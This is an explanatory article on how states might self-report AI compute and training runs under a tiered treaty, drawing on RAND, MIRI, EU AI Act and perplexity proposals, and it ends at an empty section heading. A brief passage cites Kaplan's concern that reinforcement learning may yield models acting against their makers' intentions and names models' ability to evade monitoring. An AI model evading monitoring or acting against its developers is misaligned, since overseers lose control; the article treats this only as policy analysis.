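# Self-reporting of national compute holdings and training runs under an AI treaty

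## Why a state's own figures would decide its obligations

An AI treaty would be an agreement between states to limit or supervise the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Most of the treaties researchers have proposed focus on computing power, because the largest AI models need huge amounts of it and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge what a model can do. A few states hold most of the world's AI computing power, so negotiators might sort states into classes with different duties, and a state would change class when its figures passed a set threshold. Those figures would come, at least at first, from the states themselves, and a government close to the threshold would have its own reasons to prefer one class over the other.

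### What there is to count

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips need more than 10 gigawatts of electricity, roughly twice what New York City consumes, as The Decoder reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

Arithmetic is counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Each is a single step, such as multiplying 3.1 by 2.4. The industry's standard chip for comparison is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. In theory, it can perform 1,979 trillion of these steps each second at low precision, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A person doing one multiplication a second without a break would need about 63 million years to do as many.

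A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes an AI model, and its size is the total number of FLOP it uses. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. One H100 chip running at its full rated speed would take about 1,600 years to complete a run of that size, and a hundred thousand would take about six days. In practice, chips run well below their rated speed, so the real run would take weeks.

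Data centres hold many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same performance. Epoch AI counts one of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips as 2.53 H100-equivalents and one of Amazon's Trainium2 chips as about two-thirds of one. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives the power demand of that fleet as 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes.

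Chip holdings determine how fast a state can compute, while a training run uses a total amount of computation, so the two are related as speed is to distance. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) gives the example of a machine that performs one petaFLOP (a thousand trillion operations) per second and therefore 86,400 petaFLOP in a day. A treaty threshold on one quantity can miss what a threshold on the other would catch. A state might host a million H100-equivalents used only to answer users' questions. A developer in another state might own no chips and train a very large model on rented ones. Epoch AI notes that cloud companies own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

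### Tiers, and the case for them

A tier is a class of states with the same obligations. A hypothetical treaty might have two tiers, divided at 100,000 H100-equivalents. States below that threshold would send the treaty body a short declaration (a formal report of what they hold and do) each year. States above it would also accept inspectors and give notice of every large training run before it starts.

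The argument for placing heavier duties on the states with the most compute is based on risk. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found that most of them regulate AI models above some amount of training compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm, so compute can serve as a first filter. Some of the proposals add a second and a third threshold with stricter rules at each. These thresholds all apply to models, whereas a treaty with tiers would apply the same reasoning to states. The reasoning is weaker for states, because a national total combines the chips that train frontier models (the most capable ones) with the chips that run chatbots and rank advertisements.

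Inspections cost money and expose secrets, so it makes little sense to demand them of a country with one university cluster. Many governments could not staff a demanding reporting system. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) lists differences between countries in development and governing capacity among the obstacles to cooperation on AI. Lighter duties could encourage states with little compute to sign.

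However, compute is only a proxy for a model's ability. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a developer needs to build a model of a given ability, and Scholefield and colleagues report that the proposals provide for regular revision of their thresholds for this reason. If the parties to a tiered treaty lowered a threshold from 100,000 to 60,000 H100-equivalents, a state with 80,000 would acquire new duties without buying any more chips.

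### Automatic reclassification or a vote

Reclassification means moving a state from one tier to another. If delegates vote on it, they treat the state's figure as evidence and weigh it alongside the state's explanation and their own interests. An automatic rule reclassifies the state whenever its figure is above the threshold, without a vote.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers the related question of when states that have capped the size of training runs should raise the cap. They could vote at a conference after a fixed period, or agree in advance on a condition that raises the cap once it is met. Finke wants such a condition to track the real level of risk and to leave no doubt about whether it is met, and observes that these two aims generally conflict. A chip count is clear but tracks risk only moderately well. Finke also points out that even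 a clearly defined condition can be hard to prove with evidence that every signatory trusts. Self-reported compute has this weakness, since signatories may agree on what 100,000 H100-equivalents means and still disagree about whether a particular state has them.

Finke ranks accuracy about risk first among the desirable properties, respect for sovereignty second, and verifiability third. Verifiability should probably rank higher for automatic reclassification, because delegates who distrust a number can vote accordingly, but an automatic rule would apply the number regardless.

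An automatic rule can move a state into the higher tier sooner than a vote at an annual conference. Finke cites a frontier data centre built in around four months, so a state could cross the threshold shortly after one conference and keep its lighter duties until the next. The automatic rule is faster only if states file declarations more than once a year. It also prevents a well-connected state from lobbying its allies to keep it in the lower tier, but the political pressure then shifts to the reported figure. Finke expects organisations with money at stake to work hard to satisfy a treaty's conditions whatever the drafters intended, and a government that cannot lobby for votes can still interpret which chips count in its own favour.

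### Why the figure would come from the state

A treaty body might prefer to measure compute directly, through devices in the chips that record what they do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that international proposals depend on tools, such as on-chip metering, that do not yet exist in a form fit for governance. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that experts disagree about whether such mechanisms could ever work between states. Some expect production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others consider it impossible. The board, a group of independent scientists, suggests that verification would have to begin with other techniques, including self-reporting, but warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks.

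Outsiders can estimate a fleet's computing capacity, but only coarsely. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024 at 384,000 H100-equivalents based on the company's disclosed electricity figures, and at 506,000 based on reports of its cloud spending. A treaty threshold of 450,000 would have fallen between the two estimates. For the end of 2025 the two methods nearly agreed, at 1.74 million and 1.64 million, but the range that Epoch AI considered 90% likely under the first method still ran from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Such estimates can show that a fleet is very large, but they could not settle a dispute with a government that reports holdings 5% below a threshold.

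The main attraction of self-reporting is that the owner of the chips can simply count them. But governments own few of the chips in question. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* attributes 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 to five companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. A national declaration would therefore be largely a sum of company reports, and even a government acting in good faith would pass on any mistakes in them.

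### From declaration to tier

Four steps separate a government's own figures from a change in its obligations, and they are easy to confuse. Suppose a state under the hypothetical treaty declares 96,000 H100-equivalents. This declaration is the first step, and so far the figure rests only on the state's word.

Next, an expert review team of specialists from several countries checks the state's report against agreed rules. It finds that the state holds 20,000 GB200 chips and counted each as 2 H100-equivalents, when the agreed rate is 2.53. Using the correct rate raises the state's total to 106,600 H100-equivalents. The team records this, but the state's duties stay the same, because a finding is only an opinion until someone with authority adopts it.

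An authorized body adopts a figure by certifying it, which makes it the figure used for legal purposes. The body might certify the state's number or the team's. If the state has refused to hand over its records, the body might certify an adjustment, a deliberately cautious estimate that replaces the reported figure. The state can be reclassified only after certification. Under the treaty's rule, it moves to a higher category if the certified figure crosses the threshold.

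If a treaty skips the intermediate steps and applies its rule directly to the declared figure, each state in effect picks its own tier. Much also depends on who certifies the figure. If a conference of all the parties certifies it by majority vote, the rule is automatic in name only, because the parties still vote, but one step earlier.

The Scientific Advisory Board describes a way to check training runs before they start. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would confirm the notification before granting access. That company would have its own records of who is using its chips. The check would be much less useful for a state that owns its data centres, because no outside provider would be involved.

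### Correct and complete

Reviewers can check a declaration for correctness, meaning that what the state declared is true, and for completeness, meaning that the state declared everything it should have. The state with the GB200 chips had listed all its hardware but converted some of it wrongly, so its declaration was complete but incorrect.

The opposite case is more worrying. A second state declares three data centres with 30,000 H100-equivalents each, 90,000 in all. Inspectors visit the three sites, count the chips and find every number correct. But the state also has an undeclared fourth site with 20,000 H100-equivalents, which brings its true total to 110,000 and puts it in the upper tier.

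Inspectors could not have found the fourth site by examining the three declared ones, however carefully they worked. They can test whether a declaration is correct by visiting the sites it lists. To test whether it is complete, they need information from elsewhere, such as chipmakers' sales records or a power company's accounts, and these sources have gaps too. The Scientific Advisory Board mentions smuggled chips and the renting of data-centre capacity in other jurisdictions. The problem is clearest with a nil declaration, a formal statement that a state has nothing to declare. It gives inspectors no sites or figures to check, so its value depends entirely on whether it is complete.

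Tiers make this worse in one respect, because a state that hides its fourth data centre is placed in the lower tier, where inspections are fewest.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No treaty sorts states into tiers by compute. The only binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, opened for signature in September 2024. It creates no duties aimed at general-purpose AI models, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Evidence about how a tiered treaty would work therefore has to come from proposals and older agreements on other subjects.

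Binding limits on AI are nonetheless under political debate. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out five principles for frontier AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They include a government power to block both the release and the internal training of models that pose an unacceptable risk (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the forum of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The target date is the November 2027 summit (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Amodei's rules would bind companies under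 national law, and the British announcement contains no promise that the compact would be legally binding.

The EU's AI Act already classes models by the compute that their developers report. Other fields have decades of experience with self-reporting, and the Kyoto Protocol, the Paris Agreement, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol and nuclear safeguards all rely on what states report about themselves. The drafters of a tiered AI treaty would have to decide what must be true of a self-reported figure before a legal consequence can follow from it without a vote, and the records of these regimes bear on that question.

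## What states would declare: the AI treaty proposals

Two proposals from 2025 describe declarations of chips and training runs in enough detail to show what a government would have to count. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, and two other organisations wrote a guide to checking compliance with almost any rule on large AI systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence, wrote a draft treaty with specific numbers.

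### Declared and undeclared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the RAND proposal, would have the owners and large users of compute report what they own and what they use it for, preferably through technology that keeps a developer's models, data and code secret from the inspectors. The proposal covers only large-scale use, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months, so a hospital that trains a small model to read X-rays would have nothing to report.

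Inspectors must then verify that declared uses follow the rules (correctness) and rule out undeclared uses (completeness). If the rules required every frontier model to be tested for how much it would help someone build a biological weapon, inspectors would establish that the developer trained each declared model as described, and then that the test result belongs to that model. Ruling out undeclared models would take more work. Inspectors would have to account for the use of every known data centre and satisfy themselves that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

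Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of doing this. Chips could log their own activity through built-in security features. Separate devices could tap the traffic between chips, or measure their power use. The other three methods rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The technical methods would give the most detail, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade them until researchers make substantial progress on many open problems. Whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, though their value depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

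A declaration of holdings matters even to a treaty concerned only with training runs. In the power-use layer, inspectors would estimate from electricity meters how much computing a data centre did, and check that the declared jobs add up to that amount. If an operator declares 20,000 H100s and runs them at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, they can perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and the declared jobs should add up to roughly that. But if the operator has another 5,000 chips at an undeclared site, it can use them for a secret run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP while the jobs at the declared site still match the electricity used there. An error of 5,000 chips would seldom move a state across a tier boundary at 100,000, but it is large enough to hide a run that many proposals would regulate.

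### A draft treaty with numbers

MIRI's much stricter draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, the "Strict Threshold". Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is low by current standards. According to estimates used in the paper, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the agreement would have prohibited both runs.

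A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which is any further training of a model after pretraining. The draft also treats all new training of models that existed before the treaty as post-training. A developer could therefore get permission to use 5 × 10^23 FLOP to pretrain a new model, but would break the treaty by using the same amount to improve a model that predates it. Declarations would have to include the type of training as well as the size of each run.

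The draft would require any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to sit in a monitored facility, and mandatory reporting is one way the coalition would find such clusters. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no private individuals. Chips count as one cluster if they share a location, are linked by connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would exceed the limit if they were in the same building.

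Scher and colleagues chose the chip limit so that an illegally large run on unmonitored hardware would take too long to be practical. The limit achieves this for the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which 16 H100s at 40% of their rated speed would need five years to reach. But the same chips would pass 10^22 FLOP, the level at which a run needs approval, in 18 days, so the limit does almost nothing to enforce that lower threshold. The coalition would learn of such a run only if its owner reported it or somebody informed on the owner.

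For larger clusters, the draft would use owners' reports as one source among several, along with supply-chain tracking (including chipmakers' sales records), power consumption, intelligence and short-notice inspections. Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary submission of chips could give enough assurance, because some owners would refuse and even willing governments would not trust one another. They expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Their position is a stronger form of the UN Scientific Advisory Board's warning that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks.

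Neither proposal uses a national total. The parties to MIRI's draft would be states, but its compute limits apply to clusters and runs, and Baker and colleagues would have declarations come from organisations that own or use chips. A treaty with tiers would need governments to collect these reports and add them up, and a cut-off that makes sense for a single cluster can leave many chips out of the total. Under MIRI's rule, 2,000 laboratories could hold 16 H100s each, 32,000 in total, without any of them having a covered cluster. With a cut-off in the thousands, as in the RAND proposal, a country could have a hundred sites of 900 chips each and declare nothing.

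### Counting chips

In principle, a government only has to multiply the number of chips of each type by a conversion factor, such as 2.53 for a GB200, and add the results. The conversion factors are the part most open to dispute.

A chip's value in H100-equivalents depends first on numerical precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less exact. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, the rate that MIRI's draft uses, and about twice as many at 8 bits. Nvidia's older A100 performs 312 trillion at 16 bits and has no 8-bit floating-point mode. At 16 bits, an A100 therefore counts as 0.32 of an H100. If the treaty instead compares each chip's fastest floating-point speed for AI work, including 8-bit arithmetic, the factor drops to 0.16. A state with 400,000 A100s would hold about 126,000 H100-equivalents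 by the first method and 63,000 by the second, so the choice of method would determine whether it was above or below a tier boundary of 100,000.

The draft partly solves this problem by defining an H100-equivalent by total processing performance as well as by 16-bit speed. Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100, this is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The 8-bit calculation gives almost exactly the same result, because the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so an owner of H100s gains nothing by choosing one precision over the other.

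A chip's usefulness also depends on its memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits. It performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, about 15% of an H100's speed, but has 96 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80. A hundred thousand H20s would therefore count as 15,000 H100-equivalents by speed and 120,000 by memory. Scher and colleagues consider memory less important than speed overall, but they include it in their definition of a cluster, partly because owners could otherwise spread an illegal run over many small groups of chips. Under their rule, a cluster of just 14 H20s would need monitoring. As Nvidia did with the H20, manufacturers could design chips around whatever quantity a treaty regulates.

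States would also need to agree on which chips to count, including whether to count idle ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and their definition can include hardware repurposed for AI. If a country had 120,000 H100-equivalents, of which 15,000 were still in crates because the data centre had no grid connection and another 10,000 were old chips that their owner had switched off, a declaration of working capacity would give 95,000. Scher and colleagues argue that danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, including existing stock, which is a good reason to count every chip that somebody could plug in. A finance ministry that has written off the old chips might disagree in good faith.

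Governments that already publish compute statistics did not design them for treaty declarations. The Chinese industry ministry's 2023 action plan set a target of more than 300 exaFLOPS of national computing power by 2025, with AI computing making up 35% of it. (One exaFLOPS is a million trillion operations per second.) The total includes ordinary servers and supercomputers as well as AI chips. Even the AI share, 105 exaFLOPS, can't be converted into a number of chips without knowing the arithmetic precision it assumes. It equals the rated speed of about 106,000 H100s if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, but nearly 1.6 million if it refers to standard 32-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 performs only 67 trillion operations per second.

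The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic and also breaks the results down by country. It covers only machines whose operators submit results, and Chinese operators have largely stopped submitting their newest ones. A reviewer who checked a Chinese declaration against the TOP500 would therefore be comparing figures that measure different things.

### Counting a training run

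A developer can estimate the size of a training run from the model or from the hardware. The estimate from the model uses a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and parts of words in its training text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

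The estimate from the hardware is:

training FLOP ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. A 90-day run (about 7.8 million seconds) on 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, uses about 5 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

Both figures could describe the same run, since they would agree if utilisation had been 29% instead of 40%. An outsider would have trouble telling which rate was right. A difference between the figures does not prove that anyone has lied. Chips lose time to faults and restarts, and engineers sometimes make them repeat calculations to save memory. A count of operations performed includes these repeats, but the formula based on parameters leaves them out. Baker and colleagues list duplicated operations among the practical problems that compute accounting has to solve. If a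 treaty set a threshold at 4 × 10^25 FLOP without specifying a method, the developer could choose the method that gave the figure it preferred.

The formula based on parameters is also ambiguous for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many now do. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion per token, the estimate should be 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and a reviewer who knew only the model's total size would overestimate the run's compute tenfold.

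MIRI's draft accounts for numerical precision by counting either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A developer that does 1.5 × 10^24 operations at 8 bits cannot halve the figure to adjust for the lower precision. If it does 6 × 10^23 operations at 32 bits, and each counts as two 16-bit operations, the total is 1.2 × 10^24. Both runs would be over the Strict Threshold.

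The computation used in reinforcement learning is harder to count. In this stage, which follows pretraining, a model attempts tasks such as writing code, and the developer rewards good attempts. MIRI's draft includes it in the definition of a training run, since it changes the model's parameters. But most of the computation may go into producing the attempts, which doesn't itself change the parameters. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes 5 trillion tokens of attempts and then learns from 1 trillion of them. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and learning takes another 2.4 × 10^24. One developer might report 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP and another 6.4 × 10^24 for the same work. The draft's definition covers "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", and either developer could claim to have followed it.

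A government would also need to know whether to report the largest single training run in the country or the sum of all runs. A country where a hundred developers each train a model with 10^24 FLOP has the same sum as one where a single developer uses 10^26, but only the second is likely to have a frontier model. The largest run seems the better choice for a tier based on risk, though using it would give developers a reason to divide a large run into several smaller ones on paper.

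### Whose chips, and whose run

Even if every government counted chips in the same way, they could still disagree about which chips to count as their own. Consider three states under a treaty with a tier boundary at 100,000 H100-equivalents:

- State A has 50,000 on its soil that belong to its own firms, and 60,000 that belong to a cloud company from State B.
- State B has 55,000 on its soil that belong to its own firms, and 10,000 that belong to a firm from State A.
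- State C has no data centres, but one of its developers rents all 60,000 of the chips that the cloud company keeps in State A.

Each owner uses its remaining chips itself. There are 175,000 H100-equivalents in all, and the tiers depend on the rule for assigning them.

| A state declares | State A | State B | State C | In the upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on its soil | 110,000 | 65,000 | 0 | A |
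| Chips its firms own | 60,000 | 115,000 | 0 | B |
| Chips its developers use | 60,000 | 55,000 | 60,000 | None |

If the treaty leaves the choice open, State A will prefer to count the chips its firms own, and State B the chips on its soil. State A will then declare 60,000 and State B 65,000, which puts both in the lower tier. Neither declaration will include the 60,000 chips that the cloud company keeps in State A, and both will include the 10,000 that State A's firm keeps in State B. Both declarations will still be truthful, and an inspector who visited every site listed would find no errors.

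Location is probably the best basis for declaring holdings. A government can send its own inspectors into a building on its territory, and Scher and colleagues point out that with current technology nobody can verify how chips are used without first knowing where they are. But counting by location puts the duties on the host country. A small country that has attracted foreign data centres with cheap electricity would move into the upper tier because of chips it neither owns nor uses. State C would remain in the lower tier, even though its developer might be training the most capable model of all. Counting by use would put State C in the upper tier, but rental contracts can change from week to week, and a state's total would change with them.

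Military systems create a different problem, because a government may be willing to count them but not to reveal how many there are. If other states can work out from company reports that its civilian fleet has 92,000 H100-equivalents, they can subtract that from a declared total of 107,000 and infer that its armed forces have about 15,000. The treaty could let governments declare military chips confidentially or leave them out. Leaving them out would put this state in the lower tier and give every government a reason to label data centres as military.

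A training run is even harder to assign to a country, because it can happen in several at once. Suppose a developer divides a run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP equally between data centres in three states. Each host could accurately report 4 × 10^23 FLOP, an amount that MIRI's draft would only monitor, although the full run would exceed the limit for prohibition. The draft's definition of a cluster includes chips that work together over a network, so it can treat the three sites as one. A national declaration cannot do this unless the hosts share information or the developer's home state reports the entire run. A run can also move between countries, with pretraining in one and reinforcement learning in another. It would seem sensible for the developer's home state to declare the total and each host to declare its share, so that reviewers could compare the two. Developers would then have to tell every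 host which run its chips were being used for.

### Is compute the right thing to count?

Declaring compute would be worthwhile only if compute is a useful guide to what a state's developers can build, and there is new reason to doubt that it is. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has instead recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which the EU already uses.

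The disclosure is a problem for tiers based on holdings. At 40% of their rated speed, 30,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months, so a state far below a boundary of 100,000 H100-equivalents could host one. 3,000 could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in the same time. A forum comment in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called the news very bad for treaties that rely on verifying compute, and noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that McCandlish had spoken of most models and that the largest ones may have used more. Even so, the gap between the compute needed for a frontier training run and the compute in an ordinary commercial data centre seems narrower than many people had assumed.

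The margin will also change over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep pace, a boundary of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about 33,000 after one year and 11,000 after two. MIRI's draft avoids this by restricting research into better algorithms, which few governments would accept at present.

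*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues instead for comparing developers by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would score 1. OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number, also called the pretraining loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of roughly 0.99, and the company's latest models have brought it below 0.8. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they understood their models better. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki has not proposed a level for the first limit.

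One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that it reflects improvements in how efficiently a developer uses its chips. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from OpenAI's data that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A treaty that counted only operations would miss the part of this change that came from better methods.

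A limit based on perplexity also has a serious gap, because it covers only pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan welcomed the data but objected to using perplexity as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index Kaplan used. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, while o3 scores 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though GPT-4.5 is less capable.

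Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure this gap using models whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of such models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. On those figures, a cap on perplexity could at best halve the pace of progress. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to the leading companies' closed models, especially once a cap pushed those companies to look for improvements elsewhere.

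Kaplan expects that if a treaty limited only pretraining, developers would put more into reinforcement learning, which in Kaplan's view carries a greater risk of producing models that act against their makers' intentions. The most important objection for self-reporting is that perplexity is easy to game. A developer could change its training, at almost no cost, so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable. Inspectors who reran the test would get the same misleading score, whereas a government or company that understated its chip count would have to hide physical equipment.

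Comparing countries would be difficult even if nobody gamed the results. OpenAI tested its models on a private set of its own code, and a foreign reviewer would need access to that code to use it. Developers also divide text into tokens differently and train on different material, and Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that both affect the score. An international body could write a common test and keep it secret, but it would need access to each developer's unreleased models to run it.

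Kaplan would track perplexity together with a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the concerns behind a treaty, but they are harder for a government to report because they can't be added up across a country's developers as chips can. Kaplan still regards compute as possibly the most important resource in AI research. Compute also has an advantage for sorting states into tiers, because people other than its owner can at least look for it. Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its compute between uses, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures.

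## The EU AI Act: reported training compute that changes a model's legal class

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts the most capable AI models in a separate legal class with heavier duties, usually because of the compute used to train them. The Act classifies models and binds the companies that develop them, so it can't settle how a treaty should treat states. But it is the closest thing in AI law to automatic reclassification, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had to specify how developers should work out their training compute.

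### How a model enters the upper class

The rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. Article 51 places a model in a higher class, "with systemic risk", if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to establish directly, the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total has such capabilities. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of a model in this class has extra duties to test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

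Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the extra duties apply as soon as a model meets the condition, so no official has to approve the change of class. The model's class depends on the compute the developer used, even if it reported a different figure. If a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.2 × 10^25, the model is still in the upper class and the developer is breaking the law. By contrast, if a treaty rule applies to a declared or certified figure, a state that understates its compute remains lawfully in the lower tier as long as the understatement goes undetected. In practice, a developer that understates its compute under the EU rules can ignore the extra duties until somebody checks.

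Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate compute well before a large run begins, so they usually know in advance that they will meet the threshold, and the Commission expects an estimate before pretraining starts. A developer that plans a run of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP should report that number, to two significant figures, and describe how it calculated it.

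A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep counting its training compute. Suppose it plans for 8 × 10^24 FLOP, releases the model, and six months later decides to spend another 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. The Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after pretraining starts as work on the same model, so the extra training will bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The two-week notification period starts when the developer knows the total will reach the threshold.

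### Rebuttal and designation

Along with its notification, a developer may argue that its model is an exception. It has to supply the evidence, such as test scores, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission regards those as managing the risk rather than proving there is none. The developer can see the file and comment on a draft before the Commission rejects its arguments.

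The duties continue to apply while a developer contests its model's class. If the Commission accepts the developer's arguments, the duties end on the day it tells the developer. The developer must notify again if the facts change substantially or if the information behind the decision turns out to be wrong. The model is compared with "the most advanced models", which improve over time, so scores that put a model in the upper class in 2025 might not do so in 2027.

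The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold that nobody notified it about. It can fine the developer, and the duties date back to when the model met the condition. It can also designate a model below the threshold that is as capable or as influential as the leading ones. The criteria include test results, the number of users and the tools the model can use, according to the Commission's question-and-answer document. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such a designation by issuing an alert. For a model below the threshold, the duties start only when the Commission informs the developer, who can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

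The second kind of designation is needed because a purely numerical rule can miss strong models. DeepSeek-R1 was among the strongest models in the world when it was released in January 2025, but by the estimate in MIRI's draft treaty, its training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold.

### What developers count

The Commission lets developers estimate compute from the hardware or from the model, using the same two formulas that any treaty would probably use. It has also settled several ambiguities that make the formulas give different answers. Developers should generally include all compute that contributed to the model's abilities. The table applies the rules to an invented project.

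| Work | FLOP | Counts towards the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating private training text, most of it later discarded | 1.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, including the model's attempts | 1.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Failed research experiments | 2.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Training a separate model to score the attempts | 0.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Tests of the finished model | 0.3 × 10^24 | No |

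The developer would report 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and stay in the lower class, although its chips performed 1.2 × 10^25. An inspector who knew only the chips' total output would suspect a false report. The guidelines don't name reinforcement learning, so the row on that stage follows from the general rule. On this reading, the correct figure for the 400-billion-parameter model would be the higher of the two possible figures, 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

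Developers may leave out calculations that their chips repeat to save memory, which removes one reason the two formulas give different results. The Commission's method counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. MIRI's draft does not, so a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP at 32 bits would be over 10^25 by MIRI's method and well under it by the Commission's.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, may be the most important exclusion. The compute that trained the large model doesn't count towards the small one's total. A company could train a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and keep it private, then release a capable imitation trained with only 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission could still designate the imitation, but would first have to notice it.

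### The 30% margin

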